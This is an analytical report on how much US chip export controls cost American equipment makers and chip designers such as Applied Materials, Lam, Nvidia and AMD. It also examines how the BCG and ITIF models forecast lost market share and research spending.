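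Much of the extra money went into fabs for older chips, the kind used in cars and household appliances, which the rules did not restrict. The share of sales that Rhodium expected the rules to block would have been too high for this spending even if the market forecast had been right. Because the firms could fill most of the additional orders, their lost sales did not double when the market did.

Uncertainty also raised the first estimates. According to Rhodium Group, the 2022 rules required a licence if a supplier knew that an item was going to an advanced Chinese fab or could not tell whether the fab was advanced. A cautious firm would stop shipping to every doubtful customer and count all of those orders as lost. KLA later found that some of its doubtful customers were permitted. Hill had expected this in November 2022, and he also thought that some Chinese fabs would change their technology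 to stay below the thresholds. Anton Shilov, who reported the remark in Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials*, doubted that such changes would help soon. A fab that moved from a 14-nanometre process to a 17-nanometre one would need its customers to redesign their chips, and the new chips would be larger and more expensive.

*The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington's chip war* (Lim, 2025) reports that the controls at first helped equipment makers, because Chinese chipmakers rushed to stockpile machines before Washington tightened the rules. They had good reason to hurry. Japan and the Netherlands did not tighten their own rules until 2023, and a fab needs every type of machine before it can produce anything, so a Chinese firm racing to buy Dutch printing machines would have wanted American etching and inspection machines to go with them. Many Chinese companies were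 also not yet on the Entity List but could expect to be added.

It is hard to say how much of the boom was stockpiling. Machines bought early reduce later purchases, so heavy stockpiling in 2023 and 2024 should have caused a large drop in sales in 2025. Sales to China in the second quarter of 2025 were 7 per cent lower than a year before, but sales for the full year fell by only 0.5 per cent. Either most of the machines went into working factories, or each new rule gave buyers another reason to stockpile. Both are probably true to some extent, and spending totals don't show how much each contributed.

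The boom may have helped bring on the next round of rules. In November 2024, while Washington was negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands over stricter controls, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to KLA* (2024) raised concerns about the scale of American, Japanese and Dutch equipment sales to China. The United States tightened its own rules in December.

### The decline that came later

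China's share of Applied's revenue peaked at 45 per cent in the quarter to January 2024, more than twice its level in late 2022. Lim reports that a year later the share was 31 per cent and Chinese revenue had dropped by a quarter, to $2.2 billion. Hill told analysts to expect the share to fall by about five more percentage points in the next quarter. By the quarter to October 2025 it was 29 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable. Applied Materials (2025) reported total revenue of $6.80 billion for that quarter, so Chinese revenue was about $2.0 billion, a third less than in the quarter to January 2024.

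Lam's Chinese revenue also fell that winter, but less sharply. In the last quarter of 2024 it was 10 per cent lower than a year earlier. It then recovered, and 2025 was the company's best year in China of those in the table above.

In autumn 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list, a change the industry called the 50 per cent rule. It covered customers that suppliers had been serving legally. Lam included a loss of about $200 million in its guidance for the December quarter, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call*. The stock-news site Parameter reported that Applied had $110 million of shipments blocked in the quarter to October and estimated the effect on the following year at $600 million. Washington suspended the rule after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met.

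Lam's Chinese revenue fell by $420 million in the December quarter, twice what the company had warned of, although the rule was no longer in force for most of that time. It rose by $140 million the next quarter. Since 2022, Lam's Chinese sales have changed by more than 10 per cent in about half of all quarters, so the accounts cannot show whether the rule caused a $200 million loss. Lam's guidance is better evidence of what the rule would have cost, because the company could see the affected orders when it made the forecast.

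In 2026, a firm's sales in China could grow even as China's share of its revenue fell. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that Lam's revenue from China was $2.89 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Sales there had grown by 27 per cent in a year, to the highest of any quarter since at least mid-2021. China's share of Lam's revenue still fell from 43 to 35 per cent, because total revenue grew by more than half as chipmakers elsewhere bought machines to meet demand for AI.

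China's share of revenue also swings with the timing of deliveries. Lam Research (2026) reported that only 26 per cent of its $6.72 billion revenue in the quarter to June, about $1.75 billion, came from China. That share did not hold in the following quarter.

Applied's revenue also grew quickly, rising 53 per cent from a year earlier to $10.41 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). That $3.6 billion increase was six times what Applied had expected the 50 per cent rule to cost it in a whole year.

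### Whether the loss was avoided or postponed

Applied Materials' loss seems to have come about two years later than forecast. According to TrendForce, its executives estimated that American restrictions had closed roughly 10 per cent of the Chinese equipment market to it in its 2024 financial year, and more than twice that share in 2025.

Those percentages give a rough figure for lost sales. A fifth of the $49.3 billion Chinese market is $9.9 billion, which leaves $39.4 billion open to Applied. If China supplied 29 per cent of Applied's revenue over the whole financial year, as it did in the last quarter, the company earned $8.2 billion there, or 21 per cent of the open market. The same share of the closed market would have brought in another $2.1 billion, which is within the $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion that Hill had forecast for 2023.

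The estimate could be off because Applied's revenue includes servicing, which SEMI's sales figures may not, and because Applied may have done better or worse than average with the customers it lost. The 20 per cent is also Applied's own figure, and the company wants Washington to ease the rules or make Applied's foreign rivals follow them. According to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce, Dickerson said that Applied can no longer supply memory makers or older-generation fabs in China. That can't be true of all of them, because Applied still earns more than a quarter of its revenue in the country.

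Lam has so far avoided a lasting fall in its Chinese revenue, but it stated in its October 2026 filing that licensing requirements had already reduced that revenue and that the effect could grow. Both can be true if total Chinese demand has grown faster than the restricted part of it. KLA's Chinese revenue was also largely holding up in early 2025, according to Lim.

### How much Chinese equipment makers explain

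Firms can also lose Chinese sales to local suppliers that have become good enough to replace them. Beijing has encouraged chipmakers to buy domestic machines where they can. Moonsup Shin of the consultancy Bain & Company told Lim that local firms had had some success in replacing less critical equipment. David Chuang of Isaiah Research said both governments were squeezing American suppliers. He attributed KLA's resilience to the lack of any Chinese alternative to its measuring and inspection machines.

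If Chinese suppliers were displacing Lam, its sales should have fallen relative to the market. They rose, at least up to 2025:

| Second quarter | Equipment sales in China | Lam's revenue in China | Lam's revenue as a share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7.5 billion | $0.83 billion | 11% |
| 2024 | $12.2 billion | $1.51 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $1.84 billion | 16% |

Lam's revenue includes spare parts and servicing, so the last column overstates its market share, but the trend matters more than the level. Starting from the second quarter of 2023, Lam's worst in China under the controls, makes that trend look better. Even measured from 2024, though, there is no sign of Chinese rivals pushing Lam out. Those rivals may still have taken orders that Lam would otherwise have won, particularly from buyers who could not get a licensed machine and bought a local one instead.

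Substitution is a more plausible explanation for Applied's fall, but Dickerson blamed foreign competitors, who he said could still sell to the Chinese customers that American rules had closed to Applied. If he is right, those customers bought Japanese or Dutch machines, say, and the controls caused the loss directly. Lam's filing similarly warned that the licensing rules exposed it to more foreign competition, but it named no company. Executives have some incentive to stress this explanation, because a government can do much more about uneven rules than about a capable Chinese rival.

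The controls also both helped and hurt Chinese equipment makers. Cutting fabs off from American suppliers gave those fabs a reason to try local machines and pay for their improvement, but the 2022 rules also restricted American parts and technology for making such machines in China. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, was on the Commerce Department's Unverified List, which names foreign buyers whose use of American goods officials have not been able to check. To separate the effect of local substitution from that of the controls, a forecaster would have to know how quickly firms like Naura would have improved with American parts and without a captive market.

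SEMI expects China to remain the largest equipment market through 2028, with growth moderating in 2026 after several years of heavy investment. American firms could still lose sales there gradually. Once spending stops growing, Chinese suppliers can expand only by taking sales from other firms, and American firms that still depend on China for a quarter or a third of their revenue would be among the first affected.

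## Reading the losses that chip designers report

Losses from export controls are easier to identify for chip designers than for equipment makers, whose losses are hard to separate from changes in their other orders. A rule usually blocks sales of one or two of a designer's named products on a single day, and a dollar figure often follows within weeks. The figures for Nvidia range from $400 million to $50 billion, mostly because they count different things. To interpret one, a reader needs to know whether it measures costs or sales, what period it covers, and whether it allows for substitute products and resale elsewhere.

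### The $400 million warning of 2022

At the end of August 2022, six weeks before the October rules, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 chip or the upcoming successor, the H100, to China. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD received a similar notice but did not expect it to have a material effect.

Nvidia's warning was more carefully worded than the headlines. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes the filing, in which Nvidia said its forecast for the quarter to October 2022 included about $400 million of potential Chinese sales that the new requirement might cover. According to finanzen.at (2022), Nvidia expected to lose those sales only if customers turned down its alternative products or the government did not grant licences. The $400 million was therefore the most Nvidia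 stood to lose in sales that quarter, about 7 per cent of the $5.9 billion it expected to sell worldwide.

The actual loss was far below the $400 million ceiling. Nvidia could already offer Chinese customers the A30, a slower chip outside the rule, and it soon added the A800. Its revenue for the quarter was $5.93 billion, almost exactly what it had forecast before the notice. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told investors that alternative products sold in China had largely made up for the blocked ones. The $400 million excluded other costs that Nvidia mentioned but did not estimate, such as delays to the H100's development and the expense of moving some operations out of China.

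### The $5 billion of orders in 2023

After the October 2023 revision restricted the A800 and H800 as well, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for delivery in 2024. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia had told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results.

Both statements could be true. The $5 billion was the gross value of what Chinese companies had asked to buy over a year. Nvidia was describing its total revenue over the next few months, including revenue from selling other customers the chips it could not send to China. It had more orders than chips at the time, so it could easily find other buyers.

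Nvidia's next two quarterly results show how large a loss the phrase "no meaningful effect" could cover. China and the other countries under the rule had provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or roughly $3 billion to $3.6 billion in the quarter to October 2023. In the following quarter China's share fell to around 5 per cent, or about $0.9 billion. Chinese data-centre sales had dropped by more than $2 billion in three months, while total revenue rose to a record $22.1 billion.

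The $5 billion was also a poor predictor of Nvidia's Chinese revenue the following year. Subtracting it from the $12.3 billion that Nvidia earned from Chinese customers in the year to January 2024 would have given a forecast of about $7 billion. Nvidia reported $25.0 billion, because it had replaced the banned chips with the H20 and Chinese demand had grown enormously. Some of the demand behind the cancelled orders presumably went to the H20. The controls may still have cost Nvidia a great deal that year, since Chinese companies might have spent even more on better chips, but the value of the cancelled orders doesn't measure that loss.

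### What the H20 figures count

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of the company's earnings call that May, reports that this time management had no immediate plan for another chip for China. The H20 rule also led to more figures than any earlier rule, and reports often conflated them.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | How to use it |
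|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5 billion | The most Nvidia expected, in April, to charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments | Quarter to April 2025 | Ignore it, because the next figure replaced it |
| $4.5 billion | The charge Nvidia actually booked | Quarter to April 2025 | A cost, so never add it to lost sales |
| $4.6 billion | H20s that Nvidia sold before the rule | Quarter to April 2025 | Revenue it earned, so not a loss |
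| $2.5 billion | H20 orders it could not ship | Quarter to April 2025 | Lost sales |
| $8.0 billion | H20 sales it took out of its next guidance | Quarter to July 2025 | Expected lost sales, which can be added to the $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | Sales that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said Nvidia had walked away from | Not stated | Already includes the $2.5 billion and probably the $8.0 billion |
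| $50 billion | Huang's estimate of the Chinese opportunity | One year | The size of a market, most of which Nvidia was not selling to |

The charge fell from $5.5 billion to $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter was 60.5 per cent, and without the charge it would have been about 71 per cent. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) puts the full-year margin at 71.1 per cent, down from 75.0 per cent. The charge was 2.1 per cent of the year's revenue, so it accounts for a little over half of that fall.

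Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and could not ship another $2.5 billion, so without the rule the H20 would have earned $7.1 billion in the quarter. Adding the $8.0 billion in lost sales that Nvidia forecast for the following period brings its estimate of lost sales up to late July 2025 to $10.5 billion. No later result can confirm that forecast. Nvidia beat its guidance for the quarter ending in late July by $1.7 billion, but it did so by selling more elsewhere, which does not show how many H20s China would have bought.

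Adding the charge to the lost sales gives exactly $15 billion, the same as Huang's figure, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm his number. He was talking about sales, and when he gave the number in May 2025, Nvidia still expected a charge of $5.5 billion.

### What became of the written-down stock

American accounting rules do not let a company raise the value of inventory it has written down, even if the prospects of selling it improve. Once Nvidia had written off the H20s, new export licences could not reverse the charge, and Nvidia would benefit only when it sold the chips.

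Nvidia did sell some H20 chips, though not in China. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025. They had been $4.6 billion the quarter before, so about $0.6 billion remained. Fortune (2025) reports that none of this came from China, but wrongly says that the sales added $180 million to revenue. Nvidia lists the $180 million as a release of part of the charge, which lowers costs. The sales added the full $0.6 billion to revenue.

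The release was only 4 per cent of the original $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. It released nothing in the quarter to April 2026 and an insignificant amount in the next. Almost all of the charge therefore seems to have been a real loss, though part of it covered commitments to suppliers rather than finished chips.

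These figures also allow a rough estimate of the lost profit. If H20s had a gross margin of 50 to 70 per cent, Nvidia lost $5.3 billion to $7.4 billion of profit on the $10.5 billion of sales it missed. Adding the $4.5 billion charge and subtracting the $0.6 billion it made from selling written-off chips elsewhere gives a loss of $9 billion to $11 billion in six months. Nvidia's operating profit for that half-year was $50 billion, about a sixth less than it would have been without the rule.

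### AMD's smaller loss

AMD had also designed a chip for China, the MI308, to fit the 2023 rules, and the licence requirement of April 2025 covered it too. The company warned of a charge of up to $800 million. In May it said it expected to lose $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025, about $700 million of it in the second quarter. Adding the charge to the lost revenue would count some chips twice.

AMD booked roughly the full $800 million in the second quarter, which cut its gross margin by about ten percentage points, much as the larger charge had at Nvidia. But AMD got much more of its money back than Nvidia did. In the last quarter of 2025 it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China under licence and released about $360 million of the charge, or 45 per cent. Its lost revenue for the year was therefore closer to $1.1 billion than $1.5 billion, assuming the original estimate was right. The release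 also made the fourth quarter look more profitable, because AMD sold those chips at almost no recorded cost.

AMD's total revenue grew by about a third in 2025, to $34.6 billion. The $1.5 billion would have added only a few percentage points to that growth. It is unclear why AMD could sell its inventory in China when Nvidia could not, though AMD had much less to sell, and Chinese regulators had publicly questioned the security of the H20 in particular.

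### Figures for investors and figures for officials

Securities law encourages companies to warn investors early. A listed American company that hides a serious risk can expect lawsuits when its share price falls, but it is seldom sued for warning of a loss that never comes. Filings therefore tend to give the most that the company could lose over a short period, with conditions attached. The $400 million of 2022, Nvidia's $5.5 billion and AMD's $800 million were all maximums, and only AMD's came close to the actual loss. Companies also want investors to stay calm, which may be why Nvidia paired the bad news of October 2023 with a reassurance about its results.

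Executives who want a rule changed have reason to choose a long period and a large market. Huang was Nvidia's chief executive until 11 November 2026 and spent much of 2025 urging Washington to loosen the controls. He gave no period for his $15 billion figure, so it is hard to check. At $8.0 billion a quarter, Nvidia would have lost that much by the middle of September 2025. Or he may have meant the sales value of the goods that Nvidia had written off. The $180 million release against $0.6 billion of sales suggests that an H20 cost about 30 per cent of its price, and $4.5 billion of goods at that ratio would have sold for about $15 billion. Either way, the $10.5 billion from Nvidia's filings is the better number, because it covers a stated period.

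The $50 billion figure has been used in two ways. In May 2025 Nvidia's management used it for the whole Chinese market for AI chips. In August Huang used it for Nvidia's own opportunity that year "if we were able to address it with competitive products" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's sales suggest that the first meaning is closer to the truth. Without the rule, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, a rate of about $28 billion a year. Huang told reporters in May that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. If he was right, the whole market was worth about $57 billion a year.

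Nvidia alone could have earned $50 billion only by winning back nearly the whole market, or by selling chips so much better that Chinese companies spent more. Either would require Washington to allow better chips. The $50 billion is therefore an estimate of what Nvidia would gain from a change of policy, and is not comparable with the figures in its filings.

Nvidia's board seems to have taken the policy risk seriously after Huang left. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates in first report since Huang’s exit* (2026) reports that the board created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November 2026, the day Nvidia reported its first results with Kress as interim chief executive.

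### When licences arrived and buyers did not

By August 2025 the US government had begun to license H20 sales in return for a share of the proceeds. Kress told analysts that Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the quarter to October if political problems eased, but it sold $50 million.

Climateer Investing (2025) quotes Kress's explanation from the November earnings call, that "sizable purchase orders never materialized". She blamed geopolitics and an increasingly competitive Chinese market. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The US government also caused some of the delay, because it had not yet published a regulation for its share of the proceeds when Kress spoke to investors in August.

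By October 2025, Huang was describing Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as zero. He meant the market for advanced AI chips, since Chinese customers still bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's other products. Chinese suppliers had not necessarily replaced everything Nvidia used to sell. Cambricon, one of the best-known Chinese designers of AI chips, had revenue of only about $400 million in the first half of 2025, up from almost nothing a year before, while Nvidia estimated that it had lost $10.5 billion of H20 sales by the end of July. Huawei sells far more AI chips than Cambricon but does not publish its revenue from them, so it is unclear how much of the gap it filled. Many Chinese companies were probably using stockpiled chips, renting computing power abroad or simply buying less than they wanted.

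The shift to local chips had gone further by the time the first H200s arrived in August 2026, when Chinese-made chips already dominated the market, as James reported. In May, according to a transcript on moomoo, Nvidia had licences for the H200 but did not know whether China would allow the imports. In the quarter to July, its licensed sales there were less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. They reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, and then Nvidia stopped shipping. The $2.4 billion was only about a third of the $7.1 billion that the H20 would have earned in early 2025, even though Nvidia's business elsewhere had more than doubled.

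Kress's two explanations, geopolitics and competition, don't separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own push for local chips.

### Record revenue and missing sales

Nvidia grew so fast during these years that the loss is almost invisible in its annual results.

| Year to January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion (by billing address) | 26% |
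| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion (by billing address) | 21% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The rows from 2024 onwards count customers by headquarters, which gives a higher figure for China than counting by billing address. The fall in the year to January 2023 was due more to a slump in gaming chip sales than to the controls, which applied only in the last five months of that year. Revenue from China then doubled twice under the controls, and fell only after the H20 rule. Nvidia's total revenue in the first nine months of the next financial year was $293.6 billion, more than in the whole of the year before.

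Nvidia's growth does not measure what it lost in China, although some commentators conclude from it that the company did not need that market. TNW (2026) correctly observed that Nvidia "can lose a market the size of China and grow". In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia reported record revenue of $46.7 billion, but its sales of data-centre processors fell by 1 per cent. Without the $4 billion drop in H20 sales, processor sales would have risen by about 11 per cent.

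The smallest reasonable estimate of Nvidia's lost sales for the year to January 2026 is $5.4 billion, the amount by which its Chinese revenue fell. This assumes that Chinese demand would otherwise have stayed flat. Nvidia's revenue from all other customers rose by 86 per cent that year. If Chinese revenue had grown as fast, it would have reached $46.6 billion, and lost sales would be $26.9 billion. Nvidia's own forecasts give a similar total of $26.5 billion, made up of $2.5 billion it could not ship in the first quarter and $8.0 billion in each of the other three.

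The two higher estimates are close, but both are uncertain. The $8.0 billion was Nvidia's forecast for a single quarter, and the 86 per cent was the growth rate of an AI boom that China might not have matched. More importantly, both assume that the American rule was the only obstacle to sales all year. That was nearly true for the first $10.5 billion. For the other $16 billion, which covers August 2025 to January 2026, licences were available for at least some customers, but Chinese companies bought almost nothing. The cost of the controls is near $10 billion if Beijing would have blocked the H20 anyway, and nearer $27 billion if Beijing was reacting to American restrictions.

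Nvidia sold only about $0.6 billion of H20s outside China, too little to change either figure. In 2026, however, customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply, Kress said in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She forecast growth of about 70 per cent for the next financial year and expected supply to keep limiting sales until at least January 2028. Memory was especially scarce, and an H200 sent to China uses memory that could go into a chip for someone else, so losing a Chinese order in 2026 may reduce Nvidia's total sales little or not at all.

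It may even raise profit. Kress said that the H200s shipped to China earned lower margins than Nvidia's other products. By contrast, the Chinese orders that Lam lost in 2022 had been more profitable than its average.

The supply shortage doesn't remove the loss completely. Nvidia orders chips and memory long before it sells them, and it might have ordered more if it had dependable access to China. It could also lose Chinese customers for good, which would matter once supply catches up with demand. But a forecaster should not estimate this year's loss by simply multiplying the size of the Chinese market by Nvidia's old share.

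Revenue guidance is not much help in measuring these losses. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to October, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, and it reported $115.8 billion. Sales of licensed chips to China, at $2.4 billion, accounted for almost a third of the difference.

Nvidia's next forecast was $130 billion, which again included no sales of licensed chips in China and looks like growth of 12 per cent in one quarter. However, EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s $130 Billion Forecast Lifts U.S. Futures and Asian Stocks* (2026) reports that the quarter has an extra week. Over the usual 13 weeks, the forecast would be about $121 billion, or growth of 4 per cent. The extra week is worth $9 billion, nearly four times what Nvidia had just earned from licensed chips in China, and the forecast has a margin of error of $3.9 billion either way. Investors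 could hardly have noticed the difference if the forecast had included similar sales in China.

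## Forecasting market share and research spending over several years

Forecasts in company filings cover the next quarter or year, but the feared spiral, in which lower sales weaken research and weaker research lowers sales further, would take years to develop. To estimate its effects, a forecaster has to model the whole industry, including what Chinese companies would buy instead of American chips, who would sell it to them and how American firms would respond to lower revenue.

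Two organisations have published such models in enough detail for readers to examine. The older model is in the BCG study for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) that supplied the earlier estimate of American exposure. It appeared in March 2020, when the main restriction was the listing of Huawei and other Chinese companies on the Entity List. It forecasts market share, meaning the share of world chip sales made by firms headquartered in a country, wherever they make the chips.

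### Inside the BCG model

Varas and Varadarajan built the model from six modules. Three describe the market in 2018, and the other three change it.

The first module sorts devices into seven types, such as smartphones, cars and data-centre equipment, and estimates how much companies from each region sell at home and in every other region. Chinese brands, for example, had 36 per cent of world smartphone sales by value and earned 54 per cent of that revenue at home. The next module divides the year's $474 billion of chip sales into 32 product lines and allocates each line by type of device and the device maker's home region. This gives $109 billion of demand from Chinese device makers.

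The supply module estimates who met that demand. No public data show how much of each product line American firms sell to Chinese companies, so Varas and Varadarajan mostly assumed that suppliers had the same share in China as in the world. They adjusted for Chinese chip firms, which they assumed sold only to Chinese customers, and for Japanese and South Korean firms, which they assumed sold more at home. Their $49 billion estimate of American exposure is derived from world market shares, and the rest of the forecast depends on it.

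The fourth module adjusts the sales of device brands, since Western consumers might avoid Chinese phones and Chinese consumers might avoid American ones. These shifts nearly cancelled out. The fifth contains the most important assumptions, the rules for when Chinese companies replace American chips. Companies on the Entity List replace all of them, because the model treats the listing as a complete ban. Other Chinese companies replace them as a precaution, depending on which alternatives exist:

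| Suppliers in a product line | What unlisted Chinese companies do | Share of Chinese chip demand |
|---|---|---|
| At least one non-American firm has 10% or more of the world market | Replace 50–100% of their American chips | 73% |
| No such firm, but smaller ones have 10% or more between them | Replace 30–40% in the main text, none in the appendix | 12% |
| American firms have more than 90% of the world market | Replace none | 15% |

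Because the rule uses thresholds, a small change in a rival's market share can sharply change the forecast. Suppose Chinese companies buy $6 billion of an American product each year, and its largest foreign rival has 9 per cent of the world market. Under the appendix's rule, the forecast loss is zero. If the rival's share were 10 per cent, the forecast loss would be at least $3 billion, although Chinese buyers would have almost the same choice.

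Varas and Varadarajan did not explain why their main text and appendix treat the middle group differently. That group accounts for about $13 billion of Chinese demand, and American firms supply between half and 90 per cent of it. If Chinese customers replaced 30 to 40 per cent of those American chips, the firms would lose about $2 billion to $5 billion in sales a year.

The sixth module turns lower revenue into lower research spending, and lower research spending into further lost sales.

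### The two BCG scenarios

Varas and Varadarajan ran the model for two policies. In the status quo scenario, the Entity List of the time stays in force. In the other, the US government bans all chip sales to Chinese customers.

| Change in American chip revenue, $ billion | Status quo | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Factories moving out of China | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese device brands gaining or losing sales | −1 | +4 |
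| Banned customers replacing American chips | −8 | −62 |
| Other Chinese customers replacing them as a precaution | −19 | 0 |
| Sales lost because American firms cut research | −8 | −25 |
| **Total** | **−36** | **−83** |
| Revenue, starting from $226 billion | 190 | 143 |
| Share of revenue lost | 16% | 37% |
| World market share, starting from 48% | 40% | 30% |

In the status quo scenario, the ban itself causes only $8 billion of the $36 billion loss. More than half of the loss comes from Chinese companies that could still buy American chips but choose other suppliers in case Washington bans sales to them next. This could well happen, but it is much harder to forecast than the loss of a banned customer, because it depends on what Chinese managers fear and how much worse a chip they would accept.

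The fall from 48 to 40 per cent also overstates the effect of the controls, because it is measured from the 2018 share. Varas and Varadarajan expected China's own industrial policy to reduce the American share to between 43 and 46 per cent by 2025 even without American restrictions. Compared with that forecast, the American share in the status quo scenario is 3 to 6 percentage points lower, rather than 8 points lower.

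In the full ban, Chinese customers replace $62 billion of American chips, a quarter more than the $49 billion that American firms were selling them. Part of the difference comes from sales to foreign companies that assemble devices in China, which this scenario also bans but the $49 billion excludes.

Varas and Varadarajan estimated that if firms kept research spending at the same share of revenue, they would cut it by $5 billion a year in the status quo scenario and by at least $12 billion under a full ban. If firms also tried to give shareholders an adequate return despite shrinking sales, the cuts could reach $10 billion (25 per cent) in the first scenario and about $24 billion (60 per cent) in the second.

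The lower figures are slightly too low for the assumption behind them. If a firm loses 16 per cent of its revenue and keeps spending the same share of revenue on research, its research spending falls by 16 per cent, but $5 billion is a cut of only 13 per cent. The $5 billion seems to be based on the $28 billion of revenue lost before the research cuts affect sales.

The feedback from research cuts to sales adds $8 billion, or 29 per cent, to that $28 billion. Varas and Varadarajan said they estimated it separately for each product line, from how much research the product needs and how much firms would cut, but they did not publish the rate. If each round of losses caused another round 29 per cent as large, the total would level off at about $39 billion. Under a full ban, where the feedback is 43 per cent, the total would level off at about $102 billion, or 45 per cent of revenue. The "death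 spiral" that CSIS described as the worst case would happen only if each round were at least as large as the one before.

### The ITIF model

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses a simpler and more recent model. It estimates the effect of a sudden and complete loss of the Chinese market, starting from sales in 2024. China bought 24 per cent of the $630.5 billion of chips sold worldwide that year, or $151.3 billion, and American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of China's purchases. A full ban would therefore cost them $76.7 billion in its first year, or 24 per cent of their revenue.

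Long then multiplied the loss by research intensity, which is research spending divided by revenue. At an intensity of 17.7 per cent, American firms would spend $13.6 billion less on research, a figure usually rounded to $14 billion. In the model's milder scenarios, American firms lose 50, 25 or 10 per cent of their Chinese sales, and these figures fall in proportion.

A full ban costs 37 per cent of revenue in the BCG model and 24 per cent in Long's. Direct exposure is almost the same in the two models, at 22 and 24 per cent of revenue respectively. The totals differ mostly because BCG added the feedback from research cuts and the customers outside China.

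Both of Long's main inputs come from SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025), which contains two different values for each. One page puts China at 24 per cent of the world market, but another gives sales there as $185.1 billion, which is 29 per cent. Similarly, the 17.7 per cent research intensity comes from an international comparison, and the SIA's own total for American research, $70.0 billion, is 22 per cent of sales. The choice changes the forecast considerably:

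| First-year fall in research under a full ban | Chinese market of $151 billion | Chinese market of $185 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Research at 17.7% of revenue | $13.6 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Research at 22.0% of revenue | $16.9 billion | $20.6 billion |

Long used the lower value each time, so the headline figure is the smallest of the four.

The forecast of who would gain sales is less reliable than the forecast of the total loss. Long assumed that American firms have 50.7 per cent of the Chinese market for every type of chip, though by the study's own figures they make about 65 per cent of the world's logic chips and 25 per cent of its memory. South Korean firms, the largest memory makers, therefore appear to take almost all of the $20.1 billion in lost American memory sales. Using a separate American share for each type of chip would lower the forecast total loss by only about 5 per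 cent, but it would cut the South Korean gain from $21 billion to about $13 billion.

### Why the five-year forecast has American firms losing China anyway

Long also projected the market five and ten years ahead. In one table, American firms have 28.3 per cent of the Chinese market after five years if they lose a tenth of their sales there. They had 50.7 per cent in 2024, so a reader could easily conclude that a modest restriction would reduce their share by 22 percentage points.

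Almost all of that fall would happen without any restriction. If 28.3 per cent is the share left after a loss of one tenth, the share without the restriction would be 31.4 per cent. The other scenarios in the table imply the same figure, and the ten-year table implies 26 per cent. The restriction therefore lowers the share by about 3 points.

The cause lies in the growth rates that Long describes in the appendix:

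- American sales in China grow at their average rate from 2020 to 2024, which works out at about 1.7 per cent a year. They rise from $76.7 billion to $83.6 billion in five years.
- The world market grows at its average rate from 2005 to 2024, about 5.6 per cent a year.
- China's share of the world market returns to its average for the past ten years. The published results imply that this was about 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in 2024.

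Under these assumptions, the Chinese market grows from $151 billion to about $266 billion in five years, while American sales there hardly grow. The study gives no argument for this loss of market share. It arises because Long based the growth of American sales on a recent period, when controls were already limiting them, and the growth of the Chinese market on a longer period that includes years without controls.

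This makes the forecast loss too low if American firms would otherwise have kept their share of the Chinese market. About half of a $266 billion market would be $135 billion a year, not $84 billion. But if China remained at 24 per cent of the world market, the same American share would be worth about $100 billion. It is unclear which figure Long would have chosen, because the model never projects the American share of the Chinese market directly.

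### Whether research falls with revenue

Both models assume that research spending falls at least in proportion to revenue. Long called the constant ratio conservative, arguing that firms usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. But SIA reports that the share rose in 2001 and 2002, when chip sales collapsed and firms cut research much less. The share fell in 2004 and 2021 because sales grew faster than firms had expected.

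The same thing happened in 2025. American firms' sales rose by a third, from $318 billion to $425 billion, while their research spending rose by a tenth, from $70.0 billion to $76.8 billion, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), an article by the SIA's director of market research. If research spending responded as weakly to a sudden loss as to this sudden gain, a 24 per cent fall in revenue would reduce it by about 7 per cent. That is $4 billion by Long's measure of research spending, not $14 billion. One boom year is weak evidence of how firms would behave in a crisis, but it suggests that research spending adjusts slowly when sales change.

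The assumption of a constant ratio of research to sales seems to hold up much better over a longer period. American chip firms spent $39 billion on research in 2018, and by 2025 their research spending and sales had both roughly doubled. The assumption may therefore suit a permanent loss over five years or more, which is how BCG used it, but it is less suited to the first year of a ban, where Long applied it.

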